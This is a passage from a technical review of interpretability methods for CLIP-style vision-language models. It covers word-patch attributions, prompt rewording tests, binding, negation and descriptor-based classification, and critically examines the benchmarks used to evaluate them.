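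Because pictures and captions have separate encoders, a thousand masked pictures and a thousand masked captions give a million scores with only 2,000 encoder runs. In the experiments, FIXLIP used about two million scores per explanation. But a picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, so for larger models FIXLIP first selects the most promising patches and tokens or keeps only pairs of a patch and a token.

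FIXLIP also includes pairs within the picture and within the caption, which exCLIP leaves out. The paper suggests this is why exCLIP did poorly in deletion and insertion tests. FIXLIP did best in these tests, but it may have an advantage in them because it is a masking method.

In one of the paper's examples, the strongest interaction in a picture was between the word "doll" and a patch with the printed word "dollar". An ordinary heatmap might have highlighted that patch too, but it couldn't have linked it to "doll". The next step would be to paint over the writing and see whether the score falls.

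### Is the pointing test fair?

To compare methods, the FIXLIP paper joins four ImageNet pictures into one and writes a prompt that names one to four of the objects, for example a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. A pair counts as correct if it is positive and links a word with its own object, or if it is negative and links a word with a different object. The score is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that is correct. Random values would score 0.25. These are averages over 500 inputs for CLIP ViT-B/32:

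| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIXLIP, $p=0.3$ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FIXLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Grad-ECLIP's score falls from 0.68 to 0.28 as the prompt gets longer, while FIXLIP's score with $p=0.7$ stays above 0.8. The paper concludes that methods that don't use pairs fail a basic check.

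Most of that fall is built into the test. Grad-ECLIP produces one map for the whole prompt, so the same map has to serve for every word. Even a perfect map with all its heat on the named objects can put only half of it on each word's own object when there are two, a third when there are three, and a quarter when there are four. If the words count equally, the highest possible scores are therefore 1, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25. Grad-ECLIP is already about as good as such a method can be with two or more objects. (Its 0.28 is slightly above the limit for four, so the paper's exact calculation must differ a little.)

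The test shows that one map can't separate four words, but it doesn't measure how good the map is. A fairer comparison would run Grad-ECLIP separately for "banana", "cat", "tractor" and "ball" and score the four maps. The column for one object gives a rough estimate of the result, since the picture there also contains all four objects. Grad-ECLIP scores 0.68 in that column and FIXLIP up to 0.83, so FIXLIP would probably still score higher, but by much less. However, each map would explain a different score, so the four maps couldn't show how the words combine in one caption.

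Like other localisation tests, this one gives high scores to plausible maps. With several objects, exCLIP scores highest on this test, even though FIXLIP does better in deletion and insertion tests.

### Comparing words with patches directly

Comparing vectors gives a map for each word with less computation than the pairwise calculation. In *What does CLIP see per token?*, Khan and Lee (2026) project the final vector of every patch and every text token into the shared space and take the cosine of each pair. They average the maps over 25 shifted copies of the picture and suppress weak values. The method takes 25 runs of the image encoder and needs no gradients.

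Khan and Lee discard the class token and the end-of-text token, the only two vectors that CLIP compares, so the resulting grid is not a decomposition of CLIP's score, although they describe it as one. Their maps locate objects fairly well, with the brightest point on the object 77.5% of the time on an ImageNet test. Grad-ECLIP reached 89% in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, but Khan and Lee omit it from their comparison and call their own result the best so far.

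Moeller and colleagues tested the same basic comparison without the shifting and filtering. On COCO, its strongest patch fell inside the object's box 21.4% of the time, compared with 79.0% for exCLIP. Removing patches in the order the comparison ranked them lowered the score more slowly than removing them at random. The shifting and filtering may account for much of Khan and Lee's better result.

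Some of their examples are also hard to interpret. For the caption "a woman with her dog and cat", the map for "with" covers an area between the woman and her pets. They present this as a sign that CLIP understands the relation, but a token in CLIP's text encoder can't attend to later ones, so the vector for "with" contains nothing about the dog or the cat.

### Finding the wrong word in a caption

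Word attributions can help check captions. In *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, Nam, Im and colleagues (2025) adapted GAME to find words that don't fit the picture. They kept the negative values that GAME discards, because these are evidence that a word lowers the score. They also averaged the last three layers of the text encoder instead of multiplying layers, since the product of two negative values would look like positive evidence. They counted a word as wrong if its average attribution fell below a small negative threshold.

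FOIL is a collection of COCO captions in which one noun has been replaced with a similar one. On these captions, Nam and colleagues' method ranked the wrong word lowest in 73.2% of cases with ViT-B/32 and 83.6% with the larger ViT-H/14. The masking method of Gomes and colleagues did so in 51.4% of cases with a model of the larger size. On a harder set with less common objects, Nam and colleagues' method scored 60.3% with ViT-B/32 and 71.6% with ViT-H/14.

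Nam and colleagues also tried deleting one word at a time and choosing the word whose removal raised the score most. On the harder set, this found the wrong word in 56.6% of cases and took about ten times as long as their gradient method, which found it in 71.6%. Deletion can miss a wrong word even though it measures each word's effect directly, because a wrong word doesn't always lower the score. In a caption for a snowy slope, "snowboard" may raise the score even if the man is on skis, because snowboards and snow go together. A faithful attribution for "snowboard" would then be positive, and the error would go unnoticed. Success at finding wrong words is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness.

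A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be right but misses more of the wrong words. On Rich-HF, a set of 955 generated pictures and their prompts, the method found 51.6% of the wrong words with a lenient threshold, and 36.5% of the words it flagged were wrong. With a stricter threshold, it found 23.1% of the wrong words, and 48.7% of its flags were right. Without a threshold, the method has to name a word even when the caption is correct. For example, it picked "medium" in a correct caption about a medium rare steak with broccoli.

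Results on Rich-HF also depended heavily on the kind of word. The method found 33.7% of wrong nouns but only 13.0% of wrong prepositions and 7.6% of wrong numbers. Nam and colleagues attribute this to known weaknesses of CLIP. If changing "two" to "three" barely affects the similarity score, a faithful attribution for that word will be close to zero, so improving the heatmap or word score won't reveal the mistake.

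## What does changing the wording of a prompt reveal?

Rewording a prompt and scoring the same picture again is a simple way to test a CLIP-style model, because you don't have to cover pixels or choose a layer. The picture's embedding $v$ stays the same, so the change in the score is the margin between the new text and the old one. If replacing "two" with "three" barely changes the score, the model makes little use of the number. But replacing one word can change the meaning, the grammar, the length of the sentence and the position of later words at the same time, and you can't tell from the score which of these mattered.

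### Templates and averages

A class name alone can be ambiguous. In a collection of pet photographs, "boxer" means a breed of dog, but the text encoder could encode it as an athlete. A template such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet" makes the meaning clear. Templates also make the text more like the captions CLIP was trained on, which are rarely single words. Chen and colleagues, who study ways of combining prompts, report that CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 64.2% on ImageNet with bare class names, 66.9% with "a photo of a {class}", and 68.6% with an average over 80 templates.

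To average over $K$ templates, the user embeds the class name in each one, takes the mean, and scales it back to length 1:

$$\bar t=\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert},\qquad m=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}t_k$$

This is still standard practice in 2026, and *Clipstral* uses the same 80 templates that OpenAI published with CLIP. Because the score is a sum of products, $v\cdot\bar t$ is the average of the 80 separate scores divided by the length of $m$. If there are two templates and their embeddings have a cosine of 0.8, $m$ has length 0.95, so an average score of 0.28 becomes 0.295. This division raises scores more for classes whose embeddings vary more with the wording.

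The vector averaged over 80 templates isn't the embedding of any single sentence. A heatmap for "a photo of a boat" therefore explains a slightly different classifier from the one that uses all 80 templates. A heatmap meant to explain the 80-template classifier should use the averaged vector.

It is hard to guess which template will work. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tested the templates one at a time on SigLIP 2. For the class "polecat", the template about origami was the most accurate at 84%, while the next best reached 52%, even though ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. The prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, so the word "origami" may have lowered some rival class's score more than the polecat's. Overall, averaging all the templates worked better than using any single one.

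Nor does a better template necessarily draw on more of what is in the picture. Only the part of $v$ that lies in the space spanned by the class texts can affect their scores. Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, built classifiers inside that space from the average embeddings of labelled pictures. Their accuracy hardly depended on how good the template was, although zero-shot accuracy did. So a good template seems mainly to put the class vectors in better places within a space that was already useful. (On ImageNet this says little, because 1,000 class texts span the entire embedding space.)

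### Wording can reorder the models

Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Hyper3-CLIP*. Like CLIP, their model has two separate encoders, but it compares embeddings by distance in curved space instead of cosine similarity. They tested it and two earlier models of the same kind on pictures of food, birds and flowers, using two sets of prompts. One set used the short prefixes customary for these datasets, such as "flowers : {class}.", and the other used "a photo of a {class}." throughout.

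| Model | Food, birds and flowers: short prefixes | Food, birds and flowers: "a photo of a" | All 16 datasets: short prefixes | All 16 datasets: "a photo of a" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 33.1% | 35.9% | 44.8% | 45.3% |
| UNCHA | 33.9% | 37.9% | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.3% | 42.1% | 40.6% | 47.8% |

Rewording the prompts for three datasets, while leaving those for the other 13 unchanged, moved Hyper3-CLIP from last place to first in the overall average. Its accuracy on flowers was 3.3% with the short prefixes, where guessing would give about 1%, and 42.1% with the new wording. Both results used the same image embeddings, so the low score doesn't show that the image encoder can't tell a rose from a tulip. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that training on multi-word phrases left the text encoder unprepared for such short prompts. The other two models gained only 3 to 4 points,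 so such a large drop isn't typical, but a test with a single template can't rule it out.

### One edit at a time

To find out whether a particular word matters, change that word and keep everything else. A fall in the score isn't enough, since some phrases score higher than others with every picture. The test needs a second picture, one that fits the edited text better than the first does. With $v_1$ for the picture that fits the original text $t$ and $v_2$ for the picture that fits the edited text $t'$, compute

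$$\Delta=(v_1\cdot t-v_1\cdot t')-(v_2\cdot t-v_2\cdot t')=(v_1-v_2)\cdot(t-t')$$

Suppose a photograph of a red boat scores 0.30 with "a red boat" and 0.26 with "a blue boat", and a photograph of a blue boat scores 0.25 and 0.27 with the same prompts. Changing "red" to "blue" lowers the first photograph's score by 0.04 and raises the second's by 0.02, so $\Delta=0.04+0.02=0.06$, and the scores reflect whether the colour word matches the boat. If the change had also lowered the second photograph's score by 0.04, $\Delta$ would be zero, and the drop for the first would only have shown that "blue" lowers scores in general.

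| Edit | Original | Edited | Result that would show that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a word | a red boat | a boat | The red boat loses ground to the blue boat |
| Replace an attribute | a red boat | a blue boat | The red boat loses ground to the blue boat |
| Swap two words | a red boat and a white jetty | a white boat and a red jetty | The scene with the red boat loses ground to the scene with the red jetty |
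| Add "no" | a lake with a boat | a lake with no boat | The lake with a boat loses ground to the empty lake |
| Move a phrase later | A red boat. The sky is grey. | The sky is grey. A red boat. | The red boat's lead over a blue boat under the same sky changes |

CLIP does well on some of these edits and very badly on others.

### Word order and binding

The swap in the third row tests binding, or linking each attribute to the right object. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 such cases. For example, given a picture of a crouched cat by an open door, the model has to choose between the correct caption and one that swaps the adjectives. On these attribute swaps, CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the wrong caption reversed a relation, as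 in "the grass is eating the horse" instead of "the horse is eating the grass", CLIP averaged 61% for verbs and 56% for spatial relations.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard search benchmarks, and most models found the right picture almost as often as before. If the words "horse", "eating" and "grass" are enough to pick out the photograph, a model can do this kind of task without learning word order, so training on it is unlikely to teach word order.

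*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) calculates how little a model's training loss improves when it learns binding, the ability to tell a caption from a version with its words swapped. A model without this ability gives the two captions equal probability, which adds $\log 2\approx0.69$ to its loss whenever the swap appears as the wrong answer. If swaps make up a share $\pi$ of the wrong captions, learning to bind can lower the average loss by at most about $0.69\,\pi$, plus small terms for chance repeats of the same words and for other mistakes. With one swap in 100,000 wrong captions, $0.69\,\pi$ is about 0.000007. The calculation uses one wrong caption per picture. CLIP's huge batches give swaps more chances to appear, but web pages hardly ever contain an exact swap of another picture's caption.

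Many of the wrong captions in ARO and similar benchmarks are absurd or ungrammatical, so a model can reject them without seeing the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *SugarCrepe* by having two language models choose the better-sounding caption from the text alone. One model rated plausibility and the other checked grammar. These models did better than the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing tasks.

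The flaw makes the tests easier, so it can hardly explain CLIP's poor results. But models trained on scrambled captions may have learned to spot bad grammar, which casts doubt on their reported improvements. Hsieh and colleagues found those improvements "hugely overestimated". Their replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe, uses fluent wrong captions written by ChatGPT. People removed the captions that were actually true, and the researchers then balanced the set so that neither blind model had an advantage.

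*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 scores 80% on SugarCrepe when the wrong caption replaces a word, 73% when it adds something, and 62% when it swaps two words. The paper also reports scores of 48% and 60% on ARO's two word-order tasks, which offer the true caption and four scrambled ones. Guessing would give 20%, so CLIP evidently reacts to scrambling, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the models as having little or no preference for correct order. These tasks can't show whether CLIP reacts to the broken grammar or to the changed meaning.

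### Why Winoground scores fall below chance

Winoground comes closest to the two-picture test. It has 400 hand-made cases, each with two pictures and two captions made of the same words. A model gets the text point if it scores each picture higher with its own caption than with the other, the image point if it scores each caption higher with its own picture than with the other, and the group point if it does both. Random scoring would get these points in 25%, 25% and 17% of cases, respectively. On a small subset labelled "symbolic", *Winoground* (2022) reports 39%, 4% and 4% for CLIP, and a group score of 93% for people.

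An image score so far below chance looks like proof that CLIP gets binding backwards, but there is a duller explanation:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Picture 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

In this invented case, each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other, and $\Delta$ is 0.02, so word order has some effect in the right direction. But picture 1 scores higher than picture 2 with both captions, perhaps because it is the more typical photograph, so the model gets neither the image point nor the group point. A low group score shows that the effect of word order is small compared with the other differences between the pictures, but there may still be an effect.

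Some of the cases also test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the cases need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual or nearly ungrammatical text.

### Binding information that the score doesn't use

A failed swap test doesn't show where the failure happens. The image encoder may have lost the information about which object was red, the text encoder may have lost the word order, or both may have kept the information in forms that cosine similarity can't match.

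Koishigarina and colleagues separated these possibilities with CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes. They trained simple linear classifiers on either image or text embeddings to answer questions such as "what colour is the cube?" in scenes with two objects. On combinations of colour and shape that were not in the training data, the classifiers were 96% accurate with image embeddings and 100% accurate with text embeddings, compared with 12% for guessing among the eight colours. Yet CLIP itself was only 58% accurate at choosing between the right caption and the swapped caption.

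Then they trained a single matrix $W$ and scored each pair by $v\cdot(Wt)$ instead of $v\cdot t$, with both encoders unchanged. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95%. Three dimensions are enough to see how that can happen. Let the picture and the two captions be

$$v=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0),\qquad t_{\text{right}}=(0.8,\,0,\,0.6),\qquad t_{\text{swapped}}=(0.8,\,0,\,-0.6)$$

The third coordinate separates the two captions perfectly, and the second could do the same for pictures. But both captions score 0.64, because the cosine multiplies each text coordinate only by the image coordinate in the same position. Applying a matrix that moves the text's third coordinate into second position changes the scores to 1.00 and 0.28.

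As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects. Linear classifiers still scored 66% on these encoders' image embeddings and 85% on their text embeddings. The text result should therefore be compared with 85%, not 12%, which makes it less impressive than it looks. The control weakens the image result less, though accuracy fell to around 60% in crowded scenes. The matrix helped less evenly on photographs. When trained on COCO captions, it raised the relation score on ARO from 63% to 82%, but the attribute score only from 63% to 69%.

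A competing explanation places the problem in the image encoder. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found neurons there that respond to several features, such as both circles and squares, and suggest that this mixes up the bindings. Features that shared more neurons were also harder to tell apart in the final embeddings, though they call the correlation weak. They measured confusion between single features, not between swapped pairs. The mixing may contribute to the problem, but it can't be the whole cause, because the linear classifiers could still recover bindings from the image embeddings.

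*TIE* found that the text encoder links adjectives to nouns early. Masking the adjective in the first layer often made an image generator leave the colour out of its picture, while masking it in later layers had much less effect. Lo's measurements support the same conclusion as the matrix. For 18 models, he compared the distance between a caption and its swapped version with the largest distance possible without moving either one further from a neutral list of the same words. Every model used only 25% to 35% of that maximum, so the embedding space has room to separate the captions further.

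A concept list or a linear classifier might therefore show that an image embedding links "red" to "cube" even when that link doesn't affect CLIP's choice between two captions. So an unchanged score after a word swap doesn't prove that the image encoder failed to encode anything. The embedding's contents matter to someone who feeds it to another model, but explaining CLIP's own answer requires knowing what affects the score.

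### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark called NegBench to test how models handle the word "not". In one task, the model chooses which of four descriptions matches a picture. On photographs from the VOC2007 dataset, CLIP scored 82% when the correct description was of what the picture included, but 3% when it was of what the picture did not include. Larger models and newer ones such as SigLIP did no better overall.

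The 3% is well below the 25% that guessing would give. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the options include "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog". A model that matches nouns and gives little weight to "not" will always choose the second sentence, which is wrong, because it mentions a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose sentences denying an object that was plainly visible. The 3% therefore shows that the noun outweighs the "not", but it doesn't show that "not" has no effect.

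Their synthetic pictures suit that second question better, because they generated 10,000 pairs in which one picture contains an object and the other doesn't, as $\Delta$ requires. But they used the pairs for image search and reported how much worse the models did when the captions contained a negated statement. Even ConCLIP, which was trained specifically on negation, lost 18 points. Some of that loss could come from the captions being longer and stranger. Adding a true positive statement of the same length instead would show how much.

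Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that search results can't reliably show whether a model understands negation. Search results might also overstate a model's understanding, since a search for "a beach with no people" can succeed on the word "beach" if most of the beaches in the collection are empty. The researchers also found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation, and by moving embeddings along it they could make the model better account for "no" without retraining. As with binding, the embeddings seem to contain at least some of the information, but the ordinary score reflects it poorly.

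The likely reason is again the training data, since people rarely write captions about what isn't in a photograph. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of training captions contain a negation. When searching for an empty lake with CLIP, a positive description such as "an empty lake" is therefore safer than "no boat".

### Words near the start

Moving a phrase can affect a model's results even when the meaning stays the same. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) took the first two sentences of detailed picture descriptions, about 47 tokens on average, and added "This is a photo." in front one to five times. The added sentence is true of every picture and well within the models' length limits, but it made retrieval worse for all four models they tested, and far worse for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, even with one or two copies.

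The extra sentences push the useful words back, but they also make the text odd and repetitive. Putting the same sentences at the end would separate the two effects. In a second experiment, Lavoie and colleagues avoided part of this problem by swapping the two original sentences instead of adding any. All the models again did worse, SigLIP 2 by 8.5 points. The first sentence of these descriptions is usually a summary, so the swap delays the most useful sentence, though it also makes the paragraph read less naturally. Together, the experiments make a bias towards early words quite likely.

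If deleting the last phrase of a long description barely changes the score, the concept itself may have little effect, or the model may give little weight to any text that late in the description. Moving the phrase to the front and deleting it from there would distinguish these explanations.

### Prompts that nobody wrote

Prompt learning replaces the handwritten words in a prompt with learned vectors. Each prompt takes the form $[V_1][V_2]\dots[V_M]$ followed by the class name, and training adjusts the vectors on labelled images while both encoders stay fixed. CoOp is the best-known method of this kind. The learned prompts often classify better than a handwritten template, so the words nearest to the vectors may seem to show which wording works best for the model.

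The words nearest to the learned vectors often make no sense. Training rewards accuracy, not closeness to any word, so a vector can end up far from all of them. Suppose "photo" is $(1,0)$, "paw" is $(0,1)$ and the learned vector is $(5,4)$. The nearest word is "photo", at a distance of 5.7, but the two words are only 1.4 apart. Replacing the vector with "photo" would be a much bigger change than swapping one word for the other. The text encoder also combines the vectors throughout its layers, so a single vector need not have a meaning by itself.

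Different vectors can probably work equally well, too. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) started training from phrases as different as "an example of a" and "a photo of the cool", and reports that its method is robust to the choice. Decomposing the finished class embedding into words avoids the lookup but has the problems of any dictionary method. For example, Kamiya and colleagues used decomposition and got "defend" and "baseman" for a class of farmland.

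Other methods search for real words or word fragments that score as high as possible with a picture. But the score barely rewards grammatical order, as the shuffled captions show, and does not reward phrasing that a person would use. Either kind of prompt can be checked by typing in the words that are supposed to explain it and measuring again. If the score or the accuracy drops back, the words were a poor translation.

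### The concept or the phrasing?

The most common mistake with all these tests is to attribute a changed score to the concept when the model was reacting to unfamiliar phrasing. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured the effect of phrasing alone. They ran 190 search queries over about a million video frames with seven CLIP-style models, then changed the queries in ways that should preserve their meaning. Even adding a full stop altered the rankings, and synonyms and paraphrases altered them a great deal. Reducing a query to its nouns did more damage than shuffling its words. With so many similar frames, a tiny change in scores can reorder a ranking, so these results exaggerate how much the scores moved.

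Tran and Rossetto also divide the change in ranking by the cosine distance between the two queries, and conclude that the models are most oversensitive to trivial edits such as punctuation. Part of this result may come from the division itself. For small edits, cosine distance grows with the square of the shift in the embedding, while the score changes at most in proportion to the shift. An edit with a hundredth of another's cosine distance can therefore still have a tenth of its effect on the score. Dividing by cosine distance would then make a model look more sensitive to small edits even if it were equally sensitive to all edits. The length of the shift, $\lVert t-t'\rVert$, is a better divisor, and as Lo points out, no score can change by more than that.

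Several controls help separate the effect of a concept from the effect of its phrasing. The most important is the second picture, because $\Delta$ cancels any effect that a phrase has on all pictures alike. The original and edited texts should also be equally natural, which a language model that doesn't see the pictures can check, as in SugarCrepe. Some tests would fail this check badly. For example, *HANCLIP* (2026) lists the negated template "It is not true that the opposite of {caption} holds", which people would rarely use to caption a photograph.

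Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning shows how much noise to expect. Replacing "a red boat" with "a boat that is red" should give a $\Delta$ of about zero. If several such rewordings stay within 0.01, the 0.06 for "a blue boat" is clearly about colour. If they range up to 0.05, one pair of sentences is weak evidence, and the test needs averaging over many pairs. Scoring the template with no class in it is also useful. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) found that a satellite picture's similarity to the template itself correlated with whether CLIP classified the picture correctly.

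None of this helps if the phrasing is so unfamiliar that the text encoder produces nothing useful. $\Delta$ will then be near zero for every concept, as it presumably was for most flowers with Hyper3-CLIP and the prompt "flowers : {class}." Before concluding that a model ignores "red" in a sentence, it helps to test an easy contrast in the same sentence, such as "boat" against "kitchen". If the model can't distinguish those either, the problem is the phrasing.

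## Do descriptive prompts show which attributes the model uses?

A prompt can describe a class as well as name it, as in "a hen, which has a beak". Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, proposed using such prompts both to classify pictures and to explain the answers. They asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which visual features distinguish each class in a photo, and made a separate prompt from every feature, or descriptor. If class $c$ has $n$ descriptors, its score for a picture with embedding $v$ is the average

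$$\bar s_c=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}v\cdot t_{c,j}$$

where $t_{c,j}$ is the text embedding of the prompt "{class}, which has {descriptor}" for the $j$-th descriptor. The class with the highest average wins, and the descriptors with the highest scores serve as the explanation. Menon and Vondrick's example is a picture labelled "tiger" because the model saw the stripes rather than the tail.

Here is the calculation for the lake photograph, with invented scores:

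| Prompt | Score | Class name alone | Added by the descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat, which has a hull | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| boat, which has a sail | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| boat, which has oars | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Average for "boat" | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| jetty, which has wooden planks | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| jetty, which has posts | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| jetty, which has a handrail | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
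| Average for "jetty" | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

"Boat" wins by 0.03, but the two class names alone are already 0.03 apart, and the descriptors add the same 0.01 to both classes. The explanation would still be "it has a hull", because the hull has the highest score. Menon and Vondrick's bar charts correspond to the first column of scores, so they can't show that the descriptors add nothing to the gap.

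Every prompt includes the class name because many descriptors make sense only for a particular class. A "long tail" on a mouse, for example, is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. But this means that every term in the sum also measures how well the name fits. A high score can even come from the wrong sense of a word, as when the prompt "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" brought up stock photos of jaguars.

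Menon and Vondrick's main evidence is accuracy. With ViT-B/16, descriptors raised ImageNet accuracy to 68.0%, from 64.1% with the class name alone. The same model scores 68.6% with an average over Radford and colleagues' 80 templates, which list no attributes of any class. Classification by description is itself a form of template averaging that uses a different list of templates for each class and omits the final rescaling.

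A smaller experiment gives better evidence that descriptors can matter. Menon and Vondrick added a few pictures of the word game Wordle and of the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Both became famous after CLIP was trained. Searching with descriptors found all the new pictures, while searching with the names found only one, a photograph with the ship's name legible. CLIP had little chance to learn what these names meant, so it must have matched the pictures mainly through the descriptors.

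### The same gain from random words

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptors after the class name with random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". They call this method WaffleCLIP. In a separate test, they gave every class the same random set of GPT-3's descriptors, so the prompt for a waffle might mention webbed feet. Neither kind of prompt contains any information about a class beyond its name.

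These are the average accuracies for ViT-B/32 on eight datasets. The last column leaves out the satellite dataset EuroSAT, where results varied most between random draws:

| Prompts | Eight datasets | Without EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a {class}." | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-3's descriptors for each class | 58.6% | 60.7% |
| Same random descriptors for every class | 58.2% | 60.8% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% | 60.6% |

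GPT-3's descriptors beat random text on two other CLIP models, by 0.2 points on ViT-L/14 and 0.6 on a ResNet-50. But random text alone produces most of the gain, so higher accuracy isn't evidence that CLIP uses the listed attributes to classify the image.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that GPT-3's descriptors and random text have the same effect on the model's predictions. Roth and colleagues counted how many individual predictions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. GPT-3's descriptors changed considerably more of them than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate.

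### Why nonsense can help

A class name gets a slightly different embedding in every sentence, and some of the difference is an accident of the wording. Suppose that for one photograph of a boat, the score for "boat" minus the score for "jetty" is 0.03, −0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 under four prompts. The second prompt alone gives the wrong answer, but the average difference is 0.01, which gives the right one. Averaging can help even if the extra words mean nothing, because their accidental effects differ between prompts and partly cancel.

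Roth and colleagues made 30 copies of each class embedding and added noise directly to them, but accuracy stayed the same or fell. This is expected because the noise was centred on the original embedding, so averaging many copies gives roughly the original. Changing the words in the prompt can move the average to a better position.

Roth and colleagues also tried scoring each class by its best-matching descriptor instead of the average over its descriptors. They reasoned that if the descriptors' meaning helped, choosing the best match should help too. Across eleven datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below the plain template's 55.01%.

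The fall confirms that averaging matters, but it is weaker evidence about meaning. Taking the maximum lets one accidentally high score determine a class's score, which can lower accuracy even when the descriptions are sensible. Suppose "jetty, which has a handrail" scored 0.32 by accident in the example above. The average for "jetty" would rise to 0.29, still below the boat's 0.30, but its best score would beat the boat's best score of 0.31. Classes with longer lists also have more chances of getting an accidentally high score.

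### Where meaning did help

Wrong descriptors can lower accuracy, which random text mostly doesn't do. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole descriptor lists between classes, average accuracy fell to 55.0%, more than two points below the plain template. CLIP evidently responds to the content of the descriptors. The loss was about 10 points on satellite pictures, 5 or 6 on textures and places, and almost zero on birds and pets.

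Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, found a similar result for birds. They exchanged individual descriptors between 200 species, so that the list for a cardinal, for example, described parts of other birds. The accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's method fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%. Attributes should matter most in this setting, because bird species differ in the kinds of detail that descriptors list. We therefore can't learn much about how the classifier recognised a cardinal from an explanation that quotes its list.

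Broad categories were more useful than details. Roth and colleagues had GPT-3 name what the classes of a dataset have in common, then wrote prompts such as "A photo of a food: a waffle." This raised average accuracy from 57.3% with the plain template to 59.0%, a larger gain than the descriptors gave. Adding "land use" raised accuracy on satellite images from 40.8% to 48.9%, which makes sense because class names such as "Industrial" are vague. Swapping the categories between datasets usually lowered accuracy, so their meaning seems to matter. Birds were again an exception, since "land use" and "food" worked slightly better than "bird".

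Finally, adding GPT-3's descriptors to prompts that already had random text and a broad category raised the average from 59.5% to 60.2%. The descriptors therefore help a little, but not enough to justify treating each one as a reason for the model's prediction.

### Descriptors without the class name

A more direct test removes the class name and classifies by the descriptors alone. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with a ResNet-50 CLIP model, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.5% to 15.5%. Pham and colleagues report a drop from 53.8% to 5.9% for birds. In *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models* (2023), removing the name lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 points on a second set of ImageNet pictures, whereas changing the adjectives in the descriptions lowered it by at most about 4.

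Most of the accuracy comes from the class names, but some remains without them. Guessing would give 0.1% on ImageNet and 0.5% on the birds. When Pham and colleagues mixed up the descriptors as well as removing the names, bird accuracy fell from 5.9% to 0.6%, so the right descriptors carry some information that CLIP can use.

The style of the description greatly affects accuracy. *Real Classification by Description* (Baron, Tankel and colleagues, 2024) compared short descriptors of single parts with fuller sentences, both without class names. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on birds was 3.6% with the short descriptors and 19.8% with the sentences. On food, the sentences reached 65.0%, compared with 85.4% when they included the name. Perhaps the sentences did better on food than on birds because a description of a dish lists ingredients, which are themselves names of visible things.

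GPT-4V, a chat model that accepts pictures, identified 69.4% of the birds when Pham and colleagues gave it part-by-part descriptions of all 200 species. Such descriptions can therefore contain enough information, so CLIP's low score without names must be at least partly due to difficulty matching the text to the picture. Vague descriptions could also contribute, since a phrase like "long tail" fits hundreds of animals.

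Baron and colleagues tested that step separately. For each bird, they gave CLIP one correct attribute and five wrong ones, such as "a bird with red wings" and the same phrase with other colours. CLIP chose correctly 33% of the time, where guessing would give 17%. It did better on colours (38%) than on shapes (23%), and scored only 2% on head shape. A result so far below chance suggests that some phrases score higher than others whatever the picture shows. GPT-4V averaged 72% on colours and 81% on shapes.

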